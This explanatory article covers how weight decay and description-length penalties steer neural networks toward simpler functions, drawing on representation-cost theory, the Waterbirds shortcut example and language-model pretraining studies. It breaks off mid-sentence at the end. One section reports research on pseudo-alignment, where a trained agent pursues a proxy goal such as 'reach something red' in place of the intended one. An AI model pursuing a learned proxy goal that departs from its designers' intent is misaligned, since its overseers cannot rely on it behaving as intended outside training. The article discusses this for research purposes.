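# Weight decay and description-length penalties as ways to make neural networks learn simpler solutions

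## What is simplicity pressure and what is it meant to achieve?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine its output for each input. Training uses examples to set the weights. Many different settings usually reproduce the examples equally well, so engineers often add simplicity pressure, which is any term or procedure that steers training toward simpler solutions. The two main forms are weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, and penalties on description length, which is the number of bits needed to write down a solution. The usual purpose is to produce a network that works on inputs that were not among its training examples. Some researchers who worry about the goals of future AI systems have a more ambitious use in mind.

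Take a network that labels images. Each training example pairs an image x with its correct label y, and the network with weights w returns a prediction h(x; w). The training loss is the average error over all N examples:

L(w) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(y, h(x; w))

Here ℓ scores a single prediction, and it is large when the network gives the right label a low probability. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a short step in the direction in which L falls fastest. The learning rate sets the length of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, and the method is then called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

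People train networks to generalize, meaning to give correct answers on new inputs, and a low training loss is only a means to that. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the standard vocabulary. The empirical error of a classifier is the share of training examples it gets wrong. Its true risk is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example, and the generalization gap is the difference between the two. The definition of true risk assumes that the fresh example comes from the same distribution as the training data, which matters a great deal later on.

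### Why the examples do not settle the answer

Infinitely many classifiers fit any finite set of examples but disagree on other inputs. With large networks, this is a practical problem as well as a logical one. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. A network with about 1.6 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the training images but 9.78% on test images, about what guessing would score. The same network trained on the true labels scored about 86% on the test. It could therefore have fit the true labels by storing the training examples, and failed on new ones, but training happened to find a solution that generalized better.

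A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one solution over another when both fit the data. A designer can create this bias by building a network that cannot express certain functions, or by keeping every function available but making some easier to reach. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) calls the second approach a soft inductive bias and illustrates it with polynomials. When data points lie on a straight line, many high-order polynomials can pass through all of them. Adding a penalty that grows with the order of each term makes the straight line the preferred fit, while still allowing higher-order terms if they are needed to fit the data. Simplicity pressure is a soft inductive bias whose strength the designer can adjust.

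### Three solutions to one task

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset that illustrates the difficulty clearly. It consists of photographs of birds placed on new backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear in front of an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear in front of a forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

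A network could fit these images by storing a label for each one. It could also classify them by background, labeling water scenes "waterbird" and forest scenes "landbird", and memorize the 240 or so images where that rule fails. Or it could classify them by the animal, as the designers intended.

| Solution | Training images | New images, same mix | New images, backgrounds swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
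| Lookup table | all correct | fails | fails |
| Background rule plus memorized exceptions | all correct | about 95% correct | fails |
| Animal rule | all correct | correct | correct |

The background rule is a shortcut, meaning that it relies on a feature that predicts the label in training but fails when conditions change. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) sort decision rules in much the same way. They point out that held-out images from the same source as the training set immediately expose a lookup table but are nearly useless for detecting a shortcut, because the shortcut works on them too. Only images that differ systematically from the training set can separate the background rule from the animal rule.

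This happens in real networks. The standard networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds classified every training image correctly and averaged 97.3% accuracy on test images in the original mix, but their accuracy was 60.0% on the combination of bird and background where they did worst. That is roughly what one would expect if the networks relied heavily on the background and memorized the exceptions, although accuracy figures alone cannot prove that they did. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents a related problem in medical imaging, language processing and genomics, with training pipelines that yield many predictors that score equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in deployment.

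A simplicity ranking puts all three solutions on one scale. As a rough calculation, suppose someone already has the 4,795 images and needs only the labels. Listing the labels one by one takes at most 4,795 bits. The background rule takes the bits needed to describe the difference between water and forest, plus about 1,370 bits to pick out the 240 exceptions among the 4,795 images. The animal rule takes only the bits needed to describe what makes a waterbird, because it has no exceptions.

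The lookup table is no longer the shortest option once either rule takes fewer bits than the list. The animal rule is the shortest only if describing waterbirds takes less than 1,370 bits more than describing water, and birds, with their bills, feet and plumage, surely take more bits to describe. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the same example along these lines and calls simplicity bias "a double-edged sword". It points out that the exceptions take more bits as the dataset grows, while the description of a rule stays the same length, so the shortest option can change.

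Removing the memorizing solution and choosing the intended rule over the shortcut are therefore separate tasks, and success at one is no evidence of success at the other. With very little data, simplicity pressure can fail to remove even the memorizing solution. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that accepts a string if it consists of one or more zeros followed by the same number of ones. Among all strings of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify. Listing those two can be shorter than writing a procedure that counts, but the list rejects every longer string that the intended rule accepts.

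There is a theorem in the background here, and it is easy to ask too much of it. Suppose a learner picks the shortest rule that fits n examples, and that rule takes k bits to describe in a code fixed beforehand. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error on new examples is at most

(k · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

For a 100-bit rule that fits 4,795 images, this gives an error below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. This is a strong guarantee against memorization, because memorizing a long list of labels makes k large. But it covers only new examples from the training distribution, and it applies equally to the intended rule and to a shortcut that fits the data. Yang and colleagues point out that nothing in the observations distinguishes the two.

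### Weight decay and L2 regularization

Weight decay is the older and much the more common of the two penalties. At each step, training first multiplies every weight θ by a number slightly below one and then takes the usual gradient step, with learning rate α:

θ ← (1 − λ) · θ − α · ∇L(θ)

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the decay. A weight that doesn't help reduce the loss shrinks toward zero, because only the loss gradient counteracts the decay.

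L2 regularization reaches a similar end by changing the loss. It adds the sum of the squared weights, times a coefficient:

L(θ) + (λ′/2) · ‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖ is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The gradient of the added term is λ′θ, so a plain gradient step subtracts αλ′θ from the weights. When λ′ = λ/α, this equals the shrinkage in the first formula, so the two methods are equivalent for plain SGD.

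An example from the *Weight Decay* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* shows what the penalty does. Two thermometers hang side by side, and a linear model predicts the room temperature from their readings. Weights of 1 and 1 give almost the same predictions as weights of 501 and −499, because the readings are nearly identical. The second setting amplifies the tiny difference between the readings, which in a small sample may happen to line up with the noise in the labels. Its squared weights add up to 500,002, compared with 2 for the first setting, so even a very weak penalty is enough to select the first.

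The equivalence breaks down under Adam, a popular optimizer that adapts the step size separately for each weight. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and another, v, of the squared gradient, and moves the weight by α · m/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Under L2 regularization the term λ′θ enters the gradient, so Adam divides it by √v along with everything else. Take two weights of equal size, one with typical gradients of 10 and the other with typical gradients of 0.1. The penalty shrinks the first about a hundred times more slowly than the second, for no reason that has to do with simplicity. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that for optimizers of this type no choice of λ′ reproduces weight decay. Their remedy, AdamW, keeps the shrinkage out of the adaptive step:

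θ ← θ − α · m/(√v + ε) − λ · θ

Now m and v contain only gradients of the original loss, and every weight shrinks at the same rate. Many implementations also multiply the last term by the learning rate. In that convention, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives λ = 0.1 as the typical value for training large language models. Because the learning rate is small, each step removes far less than a tenth of a weight.

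Weight decay at ordinary strength may not exert much simplicity pressure. In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues found that it raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.75% to 86.03%, and several of their networks still fit random labels perfectly with weight decay on. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that its benefits in modern networks come from changes to the course of training rather than from a limit on what the network can represent. Having small weights is also different from computing a simple function. The two are linked by the function's representation cost, which is the smallest sum of squared weights with which a given architecture can compute it.

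### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

Description length measures simplicity in bits. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares sequences of 10,000 binary digits. One is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, and a one-line program can print it. Another records tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. A sequence can be compressed only if it has some regularity, so finding a short description amounts to finding a pattern.

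The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No algorithm can compute this length in general, and it depends on the programming language. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes it by no more than a fixed number of bits, however long the data. That constant hardly matters for long sequences, but for small datasets it can determine which hypothesis looks simplest. Practical methods therefore use a more limited code whose lengths a computer can calculate. The minimum description length (MDL) principle then selects the model that minimizes the bits for the model plus the bits for the data given the model, which is the sum in the Waterbirds calculation above.

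The choice of code can change which rule counts as simpler. The error bound for short rules holds for any code chosen before looking at the data. Only a limited number of rules can have short descriptions, so a short rule is unlikely to fit a large sample by luck. Similarly, Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the guarantees of classical learning theory apply unchanged to a small class made up entirely of complicated models. They conclude that appealing to the simplicity of individual models relies on an assumption about the world that has not been argued for. That seems right for the choice between bird and background, because a code with a short word for "waterbird" and a long one for "water" would reverse the ranking, and no theorem determines which code to use.

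### Why alignment researchers take an interest

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) describes an agent that learns to navigate mazes and is rewarded for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward, and the agent may learn either goal. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, it may still navigate efficiently, but to the red objects instead of the doors. The paper calls a system pseudo-aligned if its learned goal matches the training objective on past data but not reliably beyond it.

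"Reach something red" is a proxy, meaning a different goal that gives the same or nearly the same behavior on the training data. It resembles the rule of classifying birds by their background, but Waterbirds contains about 240 images that the background rule gets wrong. The mazes contain no red-door counterexample, so more training in the same mazes cannot help, and the inductive bias alone determines which goal the network learns. If designers cannot foresee every situation in which a proxy and the intended goal lead to different behavior, they cannot supply all the missing examples either. Changing the inductive bias is then one of the few options left, and simplicity pressure is an inductive bias that anyone can strengthen by raising a coefficient.

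The hope is that the intended goal is simpler than its rivals, so that stronger simplicity pressure would favor it. But a proxy that fits the same data may be simpler still, as "red" may be simpler than "door". A simplicity penalty also discourages the network from storing exceptions, such as the 56 waterbirds on land, whether they are noise or the best evidence in the dataset of what the designers meant.

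## Which functions does weight decay favor?

Weight decay penalizes weights, but the lookup table, the background rule and the animal rule are functions. To find out which of them it favors, we have to turn the penalty on weights into a penalty on functions. The weights of one network are not enough for this, because networks with different weights can compute the same function. Consider a single unit that multiplies its input by a weight w, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies the result by an output weight a. Multiplying w by any positive number and dividing a by the same number does not change what the unit computes. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, use such a unit to show that one function can have infinitely many weight settings, with arbitrarily large norms. Only the smallest of these norms is a property of the function itself.

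### From weights to functions

The square of that smallest norm gives the representation cost. For a function f and a network with D layers of weights,

R(f) = min ‖θ‖² / D, over all weights θ that compute f

Dividing by D is a convention that doesn't change any ranking within one architecture, and for two layers it gives the factor ½ in the L2 penalty. Most of the results below also leave the biases out of the norm. A bias is a constant that shifts where a unit switches on.

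Training with L2 regularization looks for the weights that minimize L(θ) + λ′‖θ‖²/D. Sort all possible weight settings into groups, one group for each function. The loss depends only on the network's predictions, so it is the same throughout a group, and the best member of the group is the one with the smallest norm. Its penalty is λ′R(f). What remains is a choice between functions:

min over weights [ L(θ) + λ′‖θ‖²/D ] = min over functions [ L(f) + λ′R(f) ]

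*Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues, 2024) gives this equivalence for networks of any depth. The representation cost is therefore exactly the preference among functions that the penalty adds. However, the equivalence describes the minimum, and gradient descent may stop somewhere else. It also holds only for L2 regularization, which is not the same as weight decay under Adam.

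### One hidden layer

The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. ReLU stands for rectified linear unit, and it outputs [z]₊, which equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise. The whole network computes

f(x) = Σ aᵢ [wᵢ·x − bᵢ]₊ + c

Each unit adds ½(‖wᵢ‖² + aᵢ²) to the cost. Multiplying wᵢ and bᵢ by a positive number γ and dividing aᵢ by γ leaves f as it was, but changes the unit's share of the cost to ½(γ²‖wᵢ‖² + aᵢ²/γ²). This is smallest when the two terms are equal, and it then comes to |aᵢ|·‖wᵢ‖. A unit with an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 100, for example, adds about 5,000. Setting both weights to 10 gives the same function and adds only 100. So

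R(f) = min Σ |aᵢ|·‖wᵢ‖

The penalty now applies to |aᵢ|·‖wᵢ‖, which we can call the strength of a unit, rather than to squares. A squared penalty pulls a quantity toward zero in proportion to its size, so the pull fades near zero and a barely useful unit would keep a little strength. A penalty on the strength itself pulls equally hard at every size. If a small increase in a unit's strength lowers the loss by less than λ′ times the increase, that strength is exactly zero at the minimum. Statisticians use the same kind of penalty, called the lasso, to pick a few relevant variables out of many.

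Weight decay on such a network therefore favors few active units, even though the penalty does not count them directly. Ongie and Parhi prove that a network of any width never needs more than N active units to reach the minimum on N training examples, if it also has an unpenalized linear term. But N units are also enough to fit N arbitrary labels, so the bound does not rule out a lookup table. Whether weight decay disfavors a lookup table depends on how strong the table's units have to be.

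### The price of one exception

With a single input x, strength has a simple geometric meaning. Rescale every unit so that its input weight is 1 or −1. The unit then bends the graph of f at one point, where it changes the slope by |aᵢ|, so the strengths must add up to at least the total bending in f. Each unit is also flat on one side, which means that it contributes aᵢ or −aᵢ to the slope at just one end of the graph. The strengths must therefore add up to at least the absolute sum of the two end slopes as well. Savarese and colleagues proved in 2019 that nothing else is needed. Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, restate their formula:

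R(f) = max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| )

For a graph made of straight pieces, the integral is the sum of the absolute slope changes at the kinks.

| Function | Total bending | Absolute sum of end slopes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge, [x]₊ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Line, x | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Line plus a tent of height 1 and half-width 0.1 | 40 | 2 | 40 |
| Line plus a tent of height 1 and half-width 0.05 | 80 | 2 | 80 |
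| Line plus ten separate tents of half-width 0.1 | 400 | 2 | 400 |

The line costs 2 because the network has to build it from two hinges, [x]₊ − [−x]₊. Now suppose that the training points lie on this line at intervals of 0.1, except for one point in the middle, at x = c, which lies 1 above it. A tent over that point fits the exception. The slope rises by 10 at the left foot of the tent, falls by 20 at the peak and rises by 10 at the right foot, which makes 40. One network that achieves this is

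f(x) = 10[x − c + 0.1]₊ − 19[x − c]₊ − [c − x]₊ + 10[x − c − 0.1]₊ + c

The absolute values of the output weights add up to 40, and the units that form the tent also supply the slope of the line without adding to this total. No function through all the points can have a smaller total, because the average slope between neighboring points must be 1, then 11, then −9, then 1 again.

Fitting one exception thus multiplies the penalty by 20. Whether this is worthwhile depends on λ′. Suppose there are 100 examples, the loss is the average squared error, and the fit follows the line with a tent of height h added at the exception. The loss is (1 − h)²/100 and the penalty is 40λ′h once h exceeds 0.05, so the best height is 1 − 2,000λ′. The tent reaches 0.8 when λ′ = 0.0001 and nearly disappears when λ′ = 0.0005. Weight decay works against memorization in this sense because fitting an isolated exception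 adds a fixed penalty for bending, while the exception's error has a weight of only 1/N in the loss.

Total bending differs somewhat from what most people mean by complexity. A curve whose slope climbs from 0 to 1 in a thousand small steps has a total bending of 1, the same as a curve that makes the whole change at a single hinge. Bending one way and then back again adds to the penalty, and a graph must do this to pass through scattered exceptions.

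### More than one input

With several inputs a unit bends the function along a line, a plane or, in general, a hyperplane. Ongie and colleagues showed that the cost is still a kind of total bending, added up over hyperplanes. For m inputs it is roughly

R(f) ≈ ‖ Radon{ Δ^((m+1)/2) f } ‖₁

The Laplacian Δ adds up the second derivatives of f in all input directions, and raising it to the power (m+1)/2 takes m + 1 derivatives. The Radon transform, which is also used in CT scans, integrates the result over every hyperplane. The double bars add up the absolute values of these integrals. With one input, a hyperplane is a single point, and the formula reduces to the total bending from before. The formula describes networks with an unpenalized linear term. For functions that are not smooth enough, Ongie and colleagues replace it with a more general definition.

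This measure is small for functions that bend along a few flat hyperplanes. It is large for functions that bend only within a small region, because each hyperplane extends beyond the region and other units have to cancel its effect everywhere outside. In two or more dimensions, this cancellation usually fails for piecewise linear functions, and the measure is infinite for a typical one that is zero outside a bounded region. The measure can be finite for smooth bumps. As with the tent, halving a bump's radius doubles the measure.

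In *Optimal Bump Functions for Shallow ReLU Networks*, Wojtowytsch (2022) found an error in the proof behind some of the earlier claims about bumps, including a lower bound on their weight decay penalty, and directly derived the bump with the smallest penalty. In the paper's idealized setting, the function must equal 1 at one point and 0 everywhere beyond a distance of 1, with no data in between. For an odd number of inputs m, the smallest penalty for a symmetric solution is about 3.7m. If the function must instead equal 1 throughout a small ball of radius ε, the penalty grows at least exponentially with m, with a factor of (1 − ε²)^(−(m+1)/2), which is over two million for ε = ½ and m = 101.

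In a shallow network with many inputs, an isolated spike incurs a much smaller weight-decay penalty than a small plateau. A spike stores one unusual example, whereas a plateau would extend the same answer to similar inputs, so this result counts against the hope that weight decay will turn exceptions into rules. Adding a second hidden layer removes the exponential growth, which is one reason to be cautious about generalizing from shallow networks.

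### How depth changes the ranking

Another reason is that a network with one hidden layer cannot represent some functions with any finite norm. The pyramid max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|) requires an infinite norm with one hidden layer but a finite norm with two. Parkinson and colleagues show that such differences affect what a network learns. They construct functions that a network with two hidden layers and a norm penalty can learn from a number of examples that grows polynomially with the number of inputs, while a network with one hidden layer and the same kind of penalty needs exponentially many. The network with one hidden layer can approximate these functions only with an enormous norm, and for any sample of moderate size, a function with a much smaller norm fits the same examples. Minimizing the norm selects that function, which is wrong elsewhere. They also prove that whatever a network with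 one hidden layer learns from polynomially many examples, a network with two hidden layers does too.

A network without ReLUs shows most clearly what further layers do to the ranking. It multiplies D matrices together and so computes a linear map. Such a map stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions by factors s₁, s₂ and so on, and its rank is the number of factors that are not zero. The cheapest way to stretch by s is to stretch by s^(1/D) in every layer, which gives

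R = Σ sᵢ^(2/D)

The smallest weight decay penalty with which a D-layer linear network can represent a map is proportional to the sum of the map's singular values, each raised to the power 2/D. For a rank-2 map that stretches by 1 in two directions, this sum is 2 at every depth. For a rank-1 map that stretches by s in one direction, the sum is s^(2/D), which is less than 2 as long as s is below 2^(D/2). That limit is 2 for two layers, 32 for ten layers and 1,024 for twenty. As the depth grows, every nonzero term approaches 1, so the sum approaches the map's rank. Deep linear networks with weight decay therefore favor maps that use few directions, almost regardless of how strongly they stretch along them.

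In *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, Jacot (2022) looked for the counterpart of rank in deep ReLU networks. The bottleneck rank of a function f is the smallest number r such that f can first reduce its input to r numbers and then compute the output from those numbers alone, with both steps made of finitely many linear pieces. Weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights. Once a network has reduced its input to r numbers, each further layer that only copies them adds r to this sum, while the steps before and after the bottleneck add an amount that doesn't depend on depth. As depth grows, nearly all the layers become copying layers, so the smallest sum needed to represent f, divided by the number of layers, tends to at most r.

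Jacot also proved a lower bound, the Jacobian rank, which is the largest number of independent directions in which small changes to an input can move the output. The two ranks often agree, but Jacot gives an example where they differ, a map from the plane onto an X-shaped figure. The output moves along one arm at a time, so the Jacobian rank is 1. The bottleneck rank is 2, because no single number can label all the points of an X without a jump. Jacot conjectured that the cost per layer always tends to the bottleneck rank.

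Jacot found the predicted structure in a 13-layer network trained on 500 examples of a function with 50 inputs, 50 outputs and a rank of 4. Activity in the middle layers was approximately four-dimensional and the ReLUs there had almost no effect, as one would expect from layers that copy four numbers.

### The balance between rank and regularity

Rank alone would be a poor definition of simplicity, because a function of bottleneck rank 1 can fit any finite set of examples. The network can send each input to its own point on a line, then map the line to a curve that passes through all the required outputs. This curve has to twist through the output space, but rank does not penalize the twisting.

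Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, derived the missing term. For large depth,

R(f) ≈ R⁰(f) + R¹(f)/D

where R⁰ is the rank-like limit and R¹ measures regularity. R¹ is at least twice the logarithm of the product of the nonzero stretching factors of f, at any point where the derivative of f has rank R⁰, so steep functions have a high R¹. The depth D sets the balance: the deeper the network, the less steepness counts against saving a dimension.

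A rank-1 path through N outputs that vary in r dimensions gets longer as N grows, and R¹ grows roughly as 2(1 − 1/r) · log N. With enough data, a fit with the true rank r therefore has a lower weight-decay penalty. But log N grows slowly, and the number of examples Jacot's argument needs to rule out the rank-1 fit rises exponentially with depth. Very deep networks trained on modest datasets should therefore end up with too low a rank, if training finds the global minimum.

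In practice, Jacot never saw gradient descent reach a rank-1 solution that fitted such data. The ranks it found were more often too high, which does less harm because a higher-rank function can closely approximate a lower-rank one. On synthetic data with an ideal rank of 2, deeper networks settled on lower ranks, and beyond 25 layers training failed and every weight went to zero. This can happen because the penalty makes zero a local minimum for any network with more than two layers. Near zero, the part of the output that depends on the input shrinks as the D-th power of the weights, where D is the number of layers, while the penalty shrinks only as their square, so a small step away from zero adds more penalty than it removes loss.

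The individual weight matrices show the same preference. Jacot proved that in networks whose norm is close to the minimum, almost every matrix has R⁰ stretching factors close to 1, while its other factors shrink toward zero as the depth grows. Weight decay is therefore predicted to produce low-rank weight matrices in deep networks, but such matrices are not a reliable sign of weight decay, because training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, already favors small norms without an explicit penalty. In a four-class problem in the plane, Jacot found that two-layer networks drew boundaries with points where three classes meet and nine-layer networks did not, which fits the idea that the deep networks first map the plane to a line. Switching L2 regularization off changed the boundaries very little.

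The rank term doesn't help with the Waterbirds problem. A network that separates two classes needs only one output score, and any function with a single output has a bottleneck rank of at most 1. The lookup table, the background rule and the animal rule therefore have the same rank, so any preference among them has to come from regularity.

Unfortunately, weight decay penalizes steepness only weakly in a deep network. Making a tent ten times narrower multiplies its penalty by 10^(2/D), where D is the number of layers, because the network can spread the extra slope over all of them. The factor is 10 for two layers but only about 1.6 for ten. The strong pressure against narrow exceptions in the one-dimensional example therefore occurs mainly in shallow networks.

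### Deep networks as function spaces

Until recently, theorists could describe exactly which functions weight decay favors only in special cases, such as two-layer and linear networks. In 2026 Ongie and Parhi extended the theory to ReLU networks of any depth. They proved that a minimum of the penalized loss always exists and that hidden layers of N² units are wide enough to reach it. They also found that in networks with more than two layers, the penalty weight decay puts on a function does not behave like an ordinary measure of distance or size.

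With an ordinary norm, the average of two functions of size 1 never has a size above 1. Ongie and Parhi showed that it can for deep networks with at least two inputs and two outputs. For example, suppose one linear map keeps only the first coordinate of a point in the plane and another keeps only the second. Each has size 1. Their average halves both coordinates and, in a network with D layers, has size 2 · (½)^(2/D), which is 1 for two layers, about 1.41 for four and about 1.74 for ten. Weight decay in a deep network therefore tends to favor one of two solutions over a blend of them, although the theorem does not cover networks with a single output.

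Other measures of weight size lead to different conclusions about depth. Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, study the path norm, which multiplies the absolute weights along each path from input to output and adds up the products. They prove that with one input, extra depth changes this norm by at most a factor of 2. Their main example is a sawtooth made by repeatedly feeding a triangle-shaped function into itself. After ten rounds it has 1,023 kinks between 0 and 1. By the one-dimensional formula, its penalty in a two-layer network is about 2.1 million. An 11-layer network can compute it with three units per hidden layer and no weight larger than 4, and the sum of its squared weights is 675, or about 61 per layer. The sawtooth's path norm is above a million at any depth.

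Ordinary weight decay sums the squared weights across layers, while the slopes of successive layers multiply, so a deep network can produce a sharply oscillating function, such as a sawtooth, with only a small penalty. A small norm and a short description are different things in general, though the sawtooth has both, which might count in weight decay's favor.

Much of the theory for deep networks is still missing. Jacot's conjecture about the bottleneck rank remains unproved, and nobody has found an equivalent of the one-dimensional formula for networks with three or more layers. Ongie and Parhi showed that some functions need a third layer to have a finite norm, but they do not know whether any need a fourth. The theorems also cover only plain, fully connected networks. Large language models add normalization layers, which can make the size of a weight irrelevant to the function the network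 computes.

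## Does weight decay still simplify the functions learned by large language models?

Representation cost ranks functions by the smallest weight norm they require. The normalization layers in large language models undermine this ranking, because they rescale the numbers that pass through them to a standard size. RMSNorm, a common version, divides a list of numbers z by its root mean square:

norm(z) = z / √(average of zᵢ²)

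Suppose a weight matrix W feeds directly into such a layer, so that z = Wx for an input x. Multiplying W by a positive number c multiplies both z and the divisor by c, so the output stays the same. The network is then scale-invariant in W.

Halving W repeatedly doesn't change any prediction, so the L2 penalty on W can come arbitrarily close to zero for any function the network can compute. The penalty can therefore be equally small for the lookup table, the background rule and the animal rule. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) concluded that L2 regularization has no regularizing effect on such weights and instead changes how fast they learn.

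### How decay changes the learning rate

If L(cW) = L(W) for every positive c, then differentiating both sides gives c · ∇L(cW) = ∇L(W). Doubling the weights therefore halves the gradient. Now take one training step with learning rate α, an update U from the optimizer, and the convention that multiplies λ by the learning rate:

W_new = (1 − αλ) · W − α · U

Only the direction of W affects the output, so we can divide both sides by (1 − αλ)‖W‖:

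W_new / ((1 − αλ)‖W‖) = W/‖W‖ − [α / ((1 − αλ)‖W‖)] · U

Since αλ is tiny, the factor in square brackets is almost exactly α/‖W‖. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, so U stays about the same size however large W is, and the effective learning rate is α/‖W‖. Under plain SGD, U is the gradient, which shrinks as W grows, so the effective learning rate is α/‖W‖². In both cases, λ matters only because it changes ‖W‖ over the following steps.

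The size of this effect is easy to work out for SGD. Moving along W does not change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to W, and by Pythagoras

‖W_new‖² = (1 − αλ)² · ‖W‖² + α² · ‖U‖²

Without decay, the weight norm keeps growing and the effective learning rate keeps falling. With decay, growth and shrinkage balance when α‖U‖/‖W‖ is about √(2αλ). *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) describes this equilibrium. For a learning rate α of 0.001 and a decay coefficient λ of 0.1, each step then changes the weights by about 1.4% of their length. Raising either α or λ tenfold increases this to about 4.5%.

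*Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) measured the effect in an image classifier. Without decay, the growing weight norm reduced the effective learning rate by a factor of 10 over the first 50 passes through the data. The schedule of effective learning rates explained nearly all of the improvement in generalization from weight decay.

### Evidence from language-model pretraining

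Transformers, the networks behind large language models, are only partly scale-invariant. Each block adds its output to a running sum, so enlarging one block's weights increases its share of that sum. Scale also matters in the input and output layers and in the gains, the adjustable multipliers inside the normalization layers. So the algebra above isn't enough to determine what weight decay does in a language model.

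D'Angelo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with 124 million weights. Runs with λ at 0.1 or 0.3 reached a lower training loss than a run without decay, whereas a simplicity penalty should make the training data harder to fit. Even without decay, the loss on held-out text was almost the same as on training text, so there was hardly any overfitting to reduce. They then trained without decay but adjusted the learning rate α at every step so that its ratio to the weight norm, α/‖W‖, followed that of the runs with decay. The loss curves matched those of the runs with decay throughout training.

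The match required 32-bit numbers. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that makes training faster, the runs without weight decay diverged. Developers therefore have a reason to keep weight decay that concerns rounding errors rather than simplicity.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the test more precisely. They compared a 124-million-parameter model trained with λ = 0.1 to one trained with λ = 0 at the same effective learning rate. The losses differed by 0.0048 on average, less than half the 0.011 difference caused by changing only the random initial weights. In 26 other comparisons, they varied the learning rate and the weight norm together while keeping their ratio fixed. The average difference in loss stayed below 0.005 in every comparison, across models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters, three datasets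 and three optimizers.

Scale invariance can't fully explain this. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues froze the gains, which makes a network more scale-invariant, and the average gap rose from 0.0052 to 0.0184. They leave the mechanism unexplained. They also limit their claim to the loss, since two models with the same loss curve may still have different internal representations and behave differently on later tasks.

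Some of the best results came from letting the weights stay larger. Liu and colleagues matched the weight norm of a run with λ = 0.3 early in training, then let the norm grow faster, and reached a lower final loss than the run with decay. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, found something similar for Muon, an optimizer for weight matrices that many developers have adopted since 2025. Apte weakened the decay as the learning rate fell, so that the weights no longer shrank steadily late in training. A model with 932 million parameters then needed 264,000 steps instead of 374,000 to reach the same loss on held-out text. If decay helped mainly by making the final weights small, both changes should have made the results worse.

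Muon also changes what decay does to a matrix. Leaving aside an adjustment for the matrix's shape, one Muon update can raise the largest stretching factor of W by at most α, while decay lowers it by αλ times its size, so in the long run no stretching factor can exceed 1/λ. This limits how strongly a matrix can amplify its input, but unlike the L2 penalty on a deep linear network, it doesn't favor matrices that use few directions.

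### One pass over the data or many

When a model trains on its data only once, each batch contains new text. Memorizing a passage reduces the loss on later batches only if the passage comes up again, so a memorizing solution has little advantage for weight decay to remove unless the data is repeated.

In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing weight decay with and without repeated data. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 96 billion tokens (word pieces) per run. Training converged faster without weight decay when all the tokens were different. When the runs instead made 96 passes over the same 1 billion tokens, removing weight decay severely worsened the validation loss and benchmark scores of autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it.

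Diffusion language models, which fill in randomly masked tokens, performed well despite the repetition even without weight decay, although decay still improved their final results. The mask changes on each pass, so the model has to predict different tokens from the same passage, which presumably makes the passage harder to memorize. Since the amount of training was the same throughout, the value of decay seems to depend on how much a model can gain by memorizing.

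Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put a number on this. They trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters and fitted their validation losses with a formula whose simplest version is

loss = loss if every token were new + P · (extra passes) · (parameters / unique tokens)

Raising the weight decay λ from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the overfitting coefficient P by about 70%, but it also raised the loss in single-pass training at every compute budget tested. One would expect this from pressure toward simpler functions, which reduces memorization but makes the fit somewhat worse, and so helps only when there is something to memorize.

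They then trained the model size and number of passes that their full formula recommended for each setting. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is lower for better models:

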